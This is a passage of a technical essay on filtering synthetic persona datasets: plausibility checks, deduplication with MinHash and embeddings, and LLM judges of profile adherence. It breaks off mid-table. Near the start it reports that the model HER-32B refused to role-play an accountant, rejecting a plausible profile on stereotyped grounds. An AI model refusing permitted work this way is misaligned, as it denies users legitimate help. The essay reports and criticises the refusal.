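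HER-32B, one of the role-playing models in the study, applied a stricter standard. It refused to play an accountant because the profile was "contradictory", on the grounds that an accountant could not have "no education" and that high neuroticism with low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career. The objection about education is at least arguable, although someone without formal schooling can learn to keep accounts. The objection about personality is a stereotype, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but the model presented both as the same kind of fault. A developer who used such a model as a filter and saved only its yes-or-no verdicts couldn't tell whether a profile had been rejected for an arguable contradiction or because of a stereotype.

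### Checks that rely on a language model

Some prompts don't separate impossible profiles from unlikely ones. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which uses personas to test the safety of AI companions, has a model decide whether a set of attributes "can coherently describe the same person in the real world". The model must consider both internal consistency and real-world plausibility, but it gives a single verdict, which doesn't show whether a rejected profile was inconsistent or implausible.

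*Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (Inoshita and Harada, 2025) describes PersonaGen, a system that generates short texts for training emotion classifiers. PersonaGen first draws an age group, a gender, an occupation and a personality type. A rule-based filter excludes obvious impossibilities, such as an elementary school student who is a lawyer. A language model then labels each remaining persona "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and the pipeline drops only the implausible ones.

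The middle label is sensible because it lets the model mark someone as unusual without removing them. Who stays still depends on the model's judgement of whether a person is "rare but plausible" or "implausible". Inoshita and Harada evaluate the emotional texts the pipeline produces, which does not show whether the labels match how common such people are. They apply a similar check after adding education, residence, family, religion, income and a system of beliefs and values, such as traditional or progressive. At that stage, the model's idea of which values suit a young freelancer or a rural pensioner can affect who stays in the dataset.

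*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to turn real people's posts on the social network Bluesky into first-person life stories. It then prompted an LLM judge to list pairs of passages within a story that visibly contradict each other. This task is narrow enough that a reader can check each verdict by comparing the two passages.

Even on this task, the judge models often disagreed with human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 69% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61% and GPT-4.1 56%. Newer models may do better. The team used Gemini, and its agreement rate alone does not show whether it flagged too many contradictions or too few.

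The examples that Rahimzadeh and colleagues publish suggest that even people have trouble deciding what counts as an inconsistency. In one, the narrator was born into a wealthy family, has immigrant parents and wants to help them with living expenses. The team highlights this as an inconsistency, but immigrants can be wealthy and wealthy families can lose their money. In another, the narrator recalls that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time. The films came out 30 years apart, but people misremember such things and the story does not contradict itself.

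The judge found at least one contradiction in 63% of the stories from Anthology, an earlier method in which a model invents life stories without source material. The figure was 18% for Synthia's stories and 4% for short personas written by people. (The paper prints these as 0.63%, 0.18% and 0.04%, but its reported average of 0.96 contradictions per Anthology story fits only the larger figures.) Length accounts for part of the difference. The human-written personas average 33 words and Synthia's stories 311, so the personas had about twice as many flagged contradictions per word. Either people contradict themselves more than these totals suggest, or some of the flags are false alarms. If a developer limits the number of contradictions per profile, longer and more detailed profiles will fail more often.

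### Removing the too typical and the culturally foreign

Human screeners can also check for much more than contradiction. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas, 200 for testing whether models can recognise personalised answers and 1,500 for training. Annotators excluded personas that were contradictory, overly idealised, dramatised or reliant on stereotypes, as well as those whose work or way of life was "disconnected from modern society". A second round of screening prevented any one profession or set of interests from dominating.

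Most plausibility checks risk removing atypical people, but a rule against stereotypes removes people for being too typical. The rule has a purpose, because a model that generates personas can easily fall back on clichés. But many real women fit the stereotype of the devout grandmother who cooks for the whole family. Stereotyping is usually a fault of the whole set, such as when every grandmother is like this, and a reader who sees one profile at a time cannot detect it. The rule about modern society is riskier for a dataset of values because it would probably exclude the nun in the table and perhaps an Amish farmer, whose ways of life follow directly from their beliefs.

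Another kind of filter tests whether a profile suits the place where the model will be used. Han and Heo (2025), in *Not All Personas Are Worth It*, wanted personas for Korean language models. They took 200,000 from PersonaHub, a large synthetic collection, and used GPT-4o mini to decide whether each one fitted South Korean culture and society. The model accepted 85,878 and rejected 114,122. They used the same prompt to have it rewrite the rejected personas, so the final dataset still contained 200,000.

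Some edits changed only the setting, such as moving a digital anthropology professor from Britain to South Korea. Others changed what the person valued. One replaced a person's distrust of bottled-water companies with a preference for filtering water at home. Another turned a Japanese political blogger who was personally fond of Taro Aso, a former prime minister, into a South Korean blogger critical of Japan's past actions but open to reconciliation.

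Cultural relevance is a reasonable aim for a Korean dataset, but the rejected personas described people who could exist and would not be unusual in their own countries. A developer who tracks pass rates would also miss the loss, because rewriting keeps every persona and so gives a pass rate of 100% for every value, even values that the edits removed. To detect it, the developer would have to compare the values in each profile before and after the edit. Han and Heo instead had ChatGPT rate how well 500 personas fitted Korean culture, and the average rose from 3.05 to 4.55 out of 5. That rating is higher when a persona matches the model's idea of Korea, so it would not have detected the problem.

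### Does a plausibility score import the checker's idea of normal?

There is a general argument that it does. Its first premise is that a plausibility score reflects what the checker expects people to be like, which is nearly true by definition, at least when the prompt provides no population data.

The next premise is that a language model's expectations come from text and later training, and that they exaggerate how much people resemble the typical member of their group. The evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues found that models were 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas than towards congruous ones, and sometimes expressed the group's stereotypical view instead of the one in the prompt. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compared models with American survey data for people described by one, two or three demographic traits, and its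 title describes the models' "budget" as one to two dimensions. Both studies tested how models speak for a person, and a model could do this badly but still recognise that such a person exists, although HER-32B's refusal is one case where a model did not.

The next premise is that a filter removes the profiles with the lowest scores. If it does, and if people who differ from their group are scored too low, it follows from the reweighting formula that those people make up a smaller share of the remaining profiles. The size of the effect depends on how strict the threshold is and how badly the model misjudges such people.

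A more accurate checker would not necessarily solve the problem. Even if its scores matched real frequencies perfectly, a threshold would still remove people for being rare, including those the sampler had already produced at the right frequency. Suppose liberals who want more military spending make up 6% of a pool, which is the correct share. If a check rejects half of them and nobody else, their share falls to 3.1%.

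Defenders of filtering can reply that keeping impossible profiles also does harm. If a profile describes a five-year-old accountant, no response can fit both attributes, so the model writing the response has to ignore one. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the new model that it may ignore parts of a profile. In a pool like the one Xiao and colleagues sampled, up to 43% of the profiles could cause this problem.

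Direct evidence of the harm is weaker than this reasoning. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute Synthia's closer match to real survey answers largely to its having fewer contradictions than Anthology, but the two methods also differ in their source material and in the models that wrote the stories. The human-written personas had the fewest contradictions, yet in one of the two surveys their simulated answers were the furthest from the real ones (a distance of 0.58, compared with 0.34 for Synthia, where 0 is a perfect match). Avoiding contradictions evidently isn't enough to make a profile useful, and these personas were probably too short to give the model much information.

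The reply is strongest when a developer has sampled attributes independently. With the same percentages as before, independent sampling would make 12% of the pool liberals who want more military spending (30% of 40%), twice their real share. A check that rejected half of them would bring their share down to 6.4%, close to the real figure. The same filter can distort a pool that was sampled differently, so a developer needs to know how the profiles were sampled before deciding whether to use it. Even an accurate pool may not suit a developer who wants to teach a model to serve unusual people well, since that may require more examples of them than their share of the population would supply.

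None of this justifies using a plausibility score to remove contradictions. Rules like those in MatrAIx can remove them with far less risk of also removing unusual people, and a model can help by flagging the two attributes that appear incompatible so that a person can check them.

### What census and survey records can show

Records of real people can be used to test a checker, because any combination of attributes that someone reported must be possible. The closest published case is *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), which built 1,586 personas to test whether models can serve people with different values. *PERSONA* drew demographic attributes from the American Community Survey, which publishes anonymised records of individual people, and chose attributes that could not easily conflict. GPT-4 then removed about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent.

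If each profile kept one real respondent's answers together, nearly all of those rejections were mistakes, except for a few caused by errors in the census data. If the pipeline combined answers from different respondents, or added invented details before the check, some of the rejected profiles may have been impossible. Castricato and colleagues do not make clear which happened, but their flow chart places the check right after the census sampling and before a program fills in the missing details, which makes the first possibility somewhat more likely. They also do not report which kinds of people GPT-4 rejected. The 8.5% is a reason to suspect that models reject real people, but it does not measure how often they do.

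The data for a proper test exists. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* uses 15 waves of a Pew Research Center survey, with 2,524 to 10,221 respondents in each, and covers 405 pairs and 1,355 triples of traits such as age, party, religion and income. A developer could turn individual respondents' answers, including their opinions on religion or politics, into profiles and run them through the checker. Comparing rejection rates between groups would show whose profiles it wrongly removes. The study left out combinations with fewer than 20 respondents because it needed reliable estimates of how opinions were distributed. A test for false rejections could include these combinations, since one respondent is enough to show that a combination is possible.

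## When two profiles count as the same

A filter can remove a plausible profile for being too similar to another in the set. The usual similarity measures add up everything two profiles share, but two people can share nearly everything except the value the training example is about.

The profiles "A retired nurse from Leeds who firmly supports assisted dying" and "A retired nurse from Leeds who firmly opposes assisted dying" differ by one word, but fitting responses would be very different if each nurse asked how to talk to a dying friend who wants to end his life. The pair is also useful for training, because only the value can explain why the responses differ.

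### Shared words

The simplest way to find duplicates is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number, so exact copies can be found without comparing every pair. Changing one letter almost always changes the number. Exact hashing therefore keeps both nurses' profiles, but it also keeps two copies of one nurse's profile that differ only by a comma.

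To catch near-copies, many pipelines use Jaccard similarity. For two profiles with sets of distinct words A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words in both profiles divided by the number in either. Each nurse's profile has 10 distinct words. They share 9, and there are 11 altogether, so the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, both profiles survive.

Both profiles could continue: "She lives alone with two cats, sings in the church choir, grows vegetables, reads crime novels and visits her grandchildren." This would add 20 new words to each and raise the similarity to 29/31, or 0.94. The filter would then drop one nurse's profile, although the two nurses disagree about assisted dying as firmly as before. The more biography two profiles share, the less their opposed values lower the similarity. Two profiles of n distinct words that differ in one word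 have a similarity of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which exceeds 0.9 once n reaches 20.

Sets of single words also ignore word order, unlike the ROUGE-L scores reported for the Multifaceted Collection, so "She puts family before career" and "She puts career before family" have a Jaccard similarity of 1. Comparing three-word sequences would distinguish them. It would also keep the second nurse's profile, because the longer profiles share only 25 of 31 such sequences (0.81). However, more real duplicates would pass the filter because of small, harmless rewordings.

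Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions by single words in PersonaHub, the billion-persona collection introduced in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, because most of the descriptions were only one or two sentences long. Descriptions of that length can easily be shorter or longer than 20 words.

### Finding similar pairs among millions

Forty million profiles form about 800 trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash makes each comparison faster. It applies a random hash function to every word in a profile and records only the smallest result. Each distinct word across two profiles is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if both profiles contain that word. The chance of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with, say, 128 hash functions gives each profile a signature of 128 numbers, and the fraction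 of positions where two signatures match estimates J. When J is 0.9, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/128), or about 0.027.

Banding reduces the number of comparisons. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and considers a pair only if the two signatures agree on every number in at least one band. A pair with similarity s agrees on a whole band with probability sʳ, so the chance that it becomes a candidate is

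1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, used 8 bands of 16 numbers to build a collection of synthetic shoppers and business buyers, aiming for a threshold of 0.9. With those settings the formula gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 2.6% |
| 0.82 (the 10-word nurses) | 28% |
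| 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.94 (the 30-word nurses) | 97% |

The probability rises gradually with similarity, with no sharp cutoff at 0.9. If a pipeline drops one profile from every candidate pair without calculating the actual similarity, it has a 28% chance of dropping one of the nurses even when the profiles are short. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk put their false positive rate at about 2% at most, but the formula gives a rate that low only for pairs with a similarity of about 0.69 or less. Calculating each candidate pair's exact similarity would remove these errors, but the 30-word nurses would still fail.

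### Embeddings and opposite views

Word overlap misses profiles that describe the same person in different words, so pipelines often compare *embeddings* as well. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The standard comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, combined it with greedy retention. Their program goes through the profiles in sequence and keeps profile i only if

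max cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) < τ

where the maximum covers every profile j kept so far, e is a profile's embedding and τ is the threshold, in their case 0.9.

Whether this step keeps both nurses depends on how strongly an embedding reflects opinion. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) reported that sentence transformers, a common type of embedding model, group texts well by topic but do poorly at telling opposing views apart.

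Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, measured how badly embedding models track opinion. They had GPT-4o rewrite 875 opinions in two ways, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. An embedding that tracked opinion would place the first version closer to the original. Sentence-T5-XL did so in 48.3% of cases, e5-large-v2 in 26.7%, all-mpnet-base in 8.2% and BGE-large in 6.3%.

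In one example, an opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to its opposite and 0.82 to a restatement of the same view. A similarity threshold of 0.9 would keep both. Lowering the threshold enough to remove the restatement would also remove the opposite view, so no threshold removes only the restatement.

Blair and colleagues deliberately made similarity in wording conflict with similarity in opinion. Such a clear conflict is rare in ordinary writing but routine in synthetic data if a pipeline holds a biography fixed and varies one value.

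Their analysis also explains why a profile's length should matter. They split each embedding into a part that carries stance and a part that carries the rest, such as topic and style. If both embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the similarities of the two parts. Suppose the stance part makes up a share w of an embedding's squared length, and that reversing the opinion flips this part and changes nothing else. The similarity between the two opinions is then 1 − 2w, which exceeds 0.9 whenever w is below 5%. Each sentence of shared biography probably makes w smaller.

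Newer embedding models don't appear to have solved this. Blair and colleagues also tested 25 models on real votes. Given something a participant had written, each model had to predict which of two statements that participant had rated higher. Guessing would score 50%. Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, scored 60.5%, and text-embedding-3-small, which PersonaHub's developers give as their example of a suitable model, scored 59.3%. The statements differ in many ways besides stance, so the scores are only a rough guide to how often a model confuses opposites.

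Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested stance more directly. They gave Qwen3-Embedding-8B a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it, and 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting a word such as "supporting" from the instruction changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only about 0.04 on average. Fine-tuning cut the wrong-side results to 2%, but on another test set it increased off-topic results that took the requested side from 5.6% to 12.9%. A deduplicator built on the tuned model might keep the nurses apart but miss more real repeats, or merge people who merely oppose different things.

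All of these experiments concern ranking or search. No one has yet measured how many opposed profiles a cosine threshold of 0.9 deletes from a real collection.

### Matching on chosen attributes

When each profile is a structured record, a program can compare selected attributes and ignore the text. For the synthetic part of MatrAIx, Li and colleagues treated two records as duplicates if they had the same values for 14 of their 1,290 attributes. Two people with opposite views on religion would count as duplicates if they matched on all 14 attributes and religion was not one of them. A developer can at least see this risk and add religion to the list, which is much harder to do with an embedding.

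Li and colleagues chose the 14 attributes partly for their high entropy, which makes accidental matches rare. But an attribute on which 95% of people agree has low entropy (0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split), so this rule tends to exclude it, which leaves the 5% who disagree unprotected.

### What deduplication removed

PersonaHub's developers started with billions of personas and applied MinHash and then embeddings, both with a threshold of 0.9. After some further quality filtering, 1,015,863,523 remained. Later projects published more precise counts for each stage:

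| Collection and method | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk, MinHash aimed at 0.9 | about 40 million | about 4.2 million | 89.5% |
| Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk, then cosine at 0.9 | about 4.2 million | about 1 million | 76.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, cosine at 0.9 | 305,616 | 257,473 | 15.7% |
| Li and colleagues, records based on real people, exact hashing and MinHash at 0.95 | 2,264,093 | 2,222,496 | 1.8% |
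| Li and colleagues, synthetic records, 14 matching attributes | 9,999,784,874 | 9,746,848,482 | 2.5% |

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 removed 76% of one collection and 16% of another, even though MinHash had already thinned out the first. The collections were very different. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk combined four public persona collections, while Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the people behind hateful posts on the message board 4chan, to train hate-speech detectors. Embedding models also differ in the similarity scores they typically produce. Results from one project are therefore a poor guide to how much the same threshold will delete in another.

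The counts do not separate true repeats from opposites either. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk describe the profiles removed in the second pass as equivalent in meaning. If some of those profiles disagreed about assisted dying, that would matter in a set of value profiles, though it may hardly matter in a collection about what people buy.

### The profile that comes first wins

The result of greedy retention depends on the order of the profiles. Suppose a third nurse is undecided about assisted dying, and her profile has a similarity of 0.92 to each of the other two, whose similarity to each other is 0.88. If the program reaches the undecided nurse first, it keeps her and drops the other two. If it reaches the supporter first, it drops the undecided nurse and keeps the opponent.

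If the profiles were in random order, the filter would remove roughly as many supporters as opponents. But developers often generate profiles in batches or join several sources end to end. If a pipeline wrote a thousand supporters and then a thousand opponents with the same biographies, and every matching pair exceeded the similarity threshold, the filter would remove all the opponents because they came second. Shuffling first would leave about 500 of each, but it would still break up every pair, so the dataset would lose the examples in which only the value differs.

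### Should common values stay common?

Even a deduplicator that never matched profiles with opposite values would change the mix of values. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 profiles express a common value and 1,000 express a rare one. The common profiles describe 300 distinct people, with 30 near-identical profiles each, and the rare ones describe 200 people, with 5 each. Keeping one profile per person leaves 300 common profiles and 200 rare ones, so the rare value's share rises from 10% to 40%.

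Deduplication can also lower the share of profiles that hold the rare value. If the generator produced only ten clichés about holders of that value and repeated each one 100 times, deduplication would leave 300 common profiles and 10 rare ones, and the rare share would fall to about 3%. Deduplication removes repeats, which often occur because a kind of profile is common but can also occur because the model has learned little about a minority.

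The argument for evening out the mix of profiles is that a model meant to follow any profile needs to train on many kinds, and extra copies of a familiar one add little. Zhang and colleagues went further after deduplicating and picked 2,285 personas by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the persona farthest from its nearest already-chosen neighbour. They argue that random sampling picks too many personas from crowded regions, such as generic political commentators. Their method reduced the largest distance between any persona and its nearest chosen one from 0.781 to 0.686. But that distance is calculated from embeddings, so the method may increase variety in topic and wording more than variety in values.

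One reason to keep frequencies is that some datasets are meant to represent a population. NVIDIA warns that models pick up biases when their training data overrepresents some groups in a region and underrepresents others. If a million real people hold much the same views, a hundred similar profiles may be an accurate sample.

As with plausibility checks, the right choice depends largely on how the developer built the pool. In a pool sampled from census data, the number of similar people shows how common they are in the population, and deleting them loses that information. When a model writes freely, near-duplicates mostly reflect the model's own tendencies. For example, an NVIDIA pipeline for synthetic financial headlines removed 65% of a simple run of 50,000 as near-duplicates. That repetition came from the generator rather than the news, so a pool like that has no true frequencies to preserve.

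### Less destructive methods

One remedy is to compare the value text separately and drop a profile only if both its biography and its values match another's. "Supports assisted dying" and "opposes assisted dying" share two of their four distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5, however long the biographies are. Embeddings of the value text need more care, since Blair and colleagues found them unreliable on short opinions too.

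Training can help there. Blair and colleagues fine-tuned sentence-T5-XL on synthetic opinions in which wording and stance conflicted, and its score on the 875 rewritten opinions rose from 48.3% to 80.0%. In a second method, they left the original model unchanged and used people's votes on a topic to learn which directions in its embeddings tracked opinion. This method scored 81.1%, and in the earlier example it changed the similarity score of the reversed opinion from 0.87 to −0.74 and that of the restatement from 0.82 to 0.99. The original embeddings evidently contained the stance information, but other information outweighed it in ordinary cosine similarity. The second method needs separate votes for each topic, although about 50 labelled comparisons were enough to match the fine-tuned model on real votes.

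Another option is to use embeddings only to find candidates and have a second model decide whether they really agree. The second model also needs testing. When Sparacino and colleagues added a standard reranking model, which reads the query and the argument together, wrong-side results fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. Adding it to their fine-tuned system raised wrong-side results from 2% to 35.3%.

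A developer can also keep the near-copies and give them less weight in training. Each profile in a group of m near-copies could get a weight of 1/m^α. Setting α to 0 keeps the original frequencies, and setting it to 1 gives each group the same total weight, as deletion would. With α at 0.5, the rare value in the first example above would get 21% of the total weight, between its original 10% and the 40% that deletion produces. If the method wrongly groups the two nurses together, both stay in the data with less weight.

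Finally, a developer can deduplicate first and restore the intended proportions afterwards. NVIDIA's headline pipeline corrects the weights of its news categories after each round. Li and colleagues selected 400,000 synthetic records so that their million-record public release would come close to published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. None of those four is a value, so the correction could leave the balance of religious or political views as it was after deduplication. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of person that deduplication has removed entirely. If no nurses who oppose assisted dying remain, the developer has to generate new ones.

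## What it means for a response to reflect its profile

A profile can pass every check for contradictions and duplicates and still be useless for training if the response written for it would have suited anyone. In the Janus test set, 23.7% of the reference answers address the request but don't follow the profile. To remove such responses, a filter needs a definition that distinguishes adherence from generally good advice and from merely mentioning the profile.

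### Four answers to one question

In the café example, a practising Catholic who puts family before money and wants brief, direct advice without preaching asks whether to lend a brother $8,000. Four possible answers show how the definitions come apart:

| Answer | Sound advice? | Contradicts the profile? | Mentions the profile? | Reflects the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generic:** "Check the café's accounts, decide how much you could afford to lose and put any loan in writing." | Yes | No | No | Only in manner |
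| **Restating:** "As a practising Catholic who puts family first, you want it straight. Check the café's accounts, decide how much you could afford to lose and put any loan in writing." | Yes | No | Yes | Only in manner |
| **Fitting:** "Yes, if you can still pay your own bills. If the café closes anyway, let the money go and keep your brother." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Opposed:** "No. You'd probably never see the money again. Leave it in the bank." | Yes | Yes | No | Only in manner |

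The restating answer is the generic answer with an extra sentence in front. That sentence shows that the model read the profile, but the advice would have been the same for somebody who hadn't spoken to their brother in years. The opposed answer is easy to accept by mistake because it is sensible, brief and blunt, and fails only on the value that matters to the decision.

A response reflects its profile to the extent that it does what that profile calls for and a different profile would not call for. The fitting answer meets this definition without mentioning faith or family values, because someone who put savings first should get different advice.

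None of the columns shows which answer the person would prefer, because that depends partly on what the profile leaves out. For example, they may have rescued this brother twice already and be hoping someone will tell them to stop. They would then prefer the opposed answer, even though the profile describes them accurately. Adherence depends only on the profile, the request and the response.

Most published tests of adherence concern role-play, in which the model speaks as the person in the profile. A profile-conditioned response is addressed to that person, which can require the opposite behaviour. For example, a model should sound anxious when playing an anxious person but probably calm when advising one. Results from role-play are therefore better evidence of how well judges notice traits than of how well they recognise suitable advice.

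### When the profile has no bearing on the request

Suppose the same person asks how many grams of flour there are in a cup. Family, money and faith are irrelevant, and only the preference for brevity still applies, so "About 125" is a good answer. But a judge told to score how well the response reflects the profile could reasonably give it 1 out of 5. If the filter then removed it, the dataset would lose an example of a question that the person's values shouldn't affect. A model trained only on examples where the profile changes the answer might start mentioning religion in response to baking questions.

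*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) describes a related problem called *persona sparsity*, in which a profile reveals too little to predict a person's preference. For example, a judge can infer little about what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor. The judge needs a way to record that the profile doesn't have enough information to decide.

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of three labels for each aspect of a reply, which amount to aligned, indeterminate and contradictory. If the profile describes a very agreeable person, a warm reply is aligned, a flat one is indeterminate and a harsh one is contradictory. Their final score, however, uses only the probability of "aligned", so a reply that is 30% aligned and 70% indeterminate gets the same score as one that is 30% aligned and 70%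 contradictory. A developer who wanted to keep indeterminate replies but reject contradictory ones would have to save all three probabilities.

Offering a neutral option may not be enough, since models rarely declared a tie between two answers when Dong, Hu and Collier let them. It is probably safer to have the judge decide which parts of the profile matter before it sees the response, so that it can't excuse a bad answer by calling the neglected part irrelevant. Even then, a judge that doesn't treat religion as relevant to money would approve an answer recommending an ordinary bank loan to a Muslim who avoids interest.

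### One score or a checklist

In the simplest adherence check, a judge reads the profile, the request and the response, then returns a single score. Li, Wei and colleagues tested such scores on role-played replies that each expressed one Big Five trait. In the easy test, they kept the reply and replaced the profile with its opposite. In the hard test, they paired the reply with a profile for another trait, or the profile with a reply written for another trait in the same situation. A judge succeeded only if it scored the true match above every false one.

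GPT-5.4 succeeded in 97.0% of the easy cases but only 44.6% of the hard ones. Random scores without ties would succeed in half of the easy cases and a third of the hard ones. Ties explain some of the failures, because a five-point scale produces many ties. Llama 3.1 succeeded in 3.9% of the hard cases, far below chance, but did slightly better than chance when ties counted as half right. GPT-5.4 scored 78.9% by that measure. A tie is still a failure for a filter, because no threshold can keep one of two tied responses and drop the other.

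Some of the near misses may have been reasonable matches, since a warm, talkative reply written for an extravert could also suit an agreeable person. But this doesn't explain why the judges' accuracy changed when the scale went from five points to seven, or why they often gave high scores to plausible replies that were out of character.

Li, Wei and colleagues found that models judged replies better when they separately assessed what a reply set out to do, how it treated the other person and how it was worded. With this method, the open model Qwen2.5 succeeded in 68.2% of the hard cases, up from 36.5% with a single score. Part of that gain came from finer-grained scores, which seldom tie. When ties are counted as half right, the success rate rose from 71.7% to 80.9%.

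A checklist goes further and scores the response against each clause of the profile. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) did this for roles such as tutor and financial adviser, each defined by four principles. A judge used written criteria to rate whether each reply followed, partly violated or clearly breached each principle. For the tutor's principle of academic integrity, giving the complete solution was a clear breach, while giving hints and asking questions fully followed the principle.

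The separate ratings show whether a response failed and how. When models played a villain in a game, some ignored the player's safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped playing the villain. A single low score would have made these opposite faults look the same.

Combining the clauses into one score can undo that advantage. The café profile has four clauses that apply to the loan: put family before money, be brief, be direct and don't preach. The opposed answer satisfies three of the four and scores 75%. The generic answer does too, if neglecting the family clause counts as a failure. A filter with a threshold of 75% would keep both. Tripling the family clause's weight would reduce both scores to 50%, but it is simpler to require a pass on that clause whatever the total.

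### Checking for contradictions

Many pipelines ask only whether a response contradicts the profile. An early example is Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a dataset of 20,000 conversations between pairs of imagined people. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, defined a conversation D as faithful if, for every attribute π in the speakers' profiles,

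P(π | D) ≥ P(π)

In other words, reading the conversation must not make any attribute seem less likely than it did before.

The same idea can be applied to the four loan answers. Suppose a reader who hasn't seen the profile assumes there is a 40% chance that the person puts family before money. With invented but plausible figures, the answers might change that estimate as follows:

| Answer | Reader's estimate afterwards | Avoids lowering it? | Raises it? |
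|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 40% | Yes | No |
| Restating | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Opposed | 15% | No | No |

The faithfulness condition rejects only the opposed answer. Jandaghi and colleagues also required that a reader be able to infer at least one attribute of each speaker from the conversation. A similar requirement for the family clause would reject the generic answer too, but the restating answer would pass most easily.

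Their pipeline used the faithfulness check as one step in choosing among candidates. A generator model wrote several conversations for each pair of profiles. One critic, a language model with examples of unfaithful conversations in its prompt, removed candidates that clashed with a profile, and another removed toxic ones. Further critics compared the remaining candidates on qualities such as depth, and a majority vote picked the best. The generator then used the winners to write the next round.

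Under this arrangement, a conversation that barely reflects its profiles can beat one that reflects them well, because general quality decides the final vote. The human evaluation fits that concern, since the conversations became more convincing over three rounds but not more faithful. The share of synthetic conversations that people identified as the artificial one in a pair fell from 17.2% to 8.8%, while the share they rated faithful went from 78.5% to 80.5% and then 76.6%. The critics also ran on the same model as the generator, so they may have shared its blind spots.

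The synthetic dataset seems to rely less on repeating the profile than Persona-Chat, the human-written collection it started from. When a simple word-matching program had to pick the next line of a conversation, giving it the profiles raised its success rate from 18.7% to 36.9% on Persona-Chat, but only from 19.9% to 26.2% on the synthetic conversations. Jandaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to people copying words from their assigned profiles. A filter that measured adherence by shared words would have given higher scores to lines that copied the profile.

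### Guessing the profile and swapping it

Another way to test a response is to have a judge pick its profile from several candidates. With four candidates, the judge should be right about a quarter of the time if the response is generic, and much more often if it strongly reflects its profile.

This works only if the judge is good at the task. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on dialogue from novels, scripts and educational videos. The model saw two turns of a conversation and had to match the second to one of four or five profiles, most of them chosen to be similar to the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%.

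The gap is hard to interpret because the benchmark kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, had been unsure or wrong. The volunteers also saw different items, chosen from those DeepSeek-R1 had confidently gotten wrong. The results show that some cases are easy for people and hard for models, but not how common these cases are in ordinary data. Newer models may do better.

Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to rely on speaking style to identify a speaker, whereas people worked out what the speaker was trying to do. In one example, Harry Potter is thinking about Ron, and someone replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker because the reply sounded measured and logical, and gave Ron, the right answer, 10%. A judge that also relies on style might approve the opposed loan answer because it is suitably blunt.

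In a swap test, a judge scores a response against its real profile and then against an opposite one, such as that of someone who puts savings before relatives. A response that fits its real profile might score 5 and then 2, while a generic response might score 3 both times. If the judge gives the fitting response 5 both times, it is probably ignoring the profile.

Opposite profiles are the easy case, as GPT-5.4's 97.0% shows, so a thorough test would also use profiles that differ only slightly. Many values also have no single opposite. A devout Catholic's profile could be swapped with that of an atheist, a lapsed Catholic or a devout Hindu, and each swap would test something different. The Multifaceted Collection already includes alternatives, because each instruction has three system messages, each with its own response. A judge could score all nine combinations of message and response,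 and each response should usually score highest with its own message.

A response can pass both tests by restating the profile, even if its advice is generic. For example, the opening "As a practising Catholic who puts family first" reveals the hidden profile and conflicts with the swapped one. Before running either test, a developer can reduce this problem by deleting sentences that only describe the user.

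### Ten traits in four environments

MatrAIx includes a controlled experiment that uses opposite profiles differently. Its simulated users answer surveys, talk to chatbots, browse websites and operate apps. Li and colleagues chose ten traits that a short record of behaviour could reveal, including politeness, humour, emoji use, wordiness and how much someone comments their code. For each trait in each environment, they ran five personas with one extreme of the trait and five with the other, for a total of 400 trials. A judge read what the agent had done and decided whether it showed the assigned behaviour. In the survey, for example, a persona meant to be impolite wrote, "Hey, you forgot the attachment. Again."

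With Claude Opus 4.8 playing the personas, 366 of the 400 trials succeeded (91.5%). The results for each environment, with 100 trials in each, were:

| Model playing the personas | Survey | Chatbot | Web | App | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
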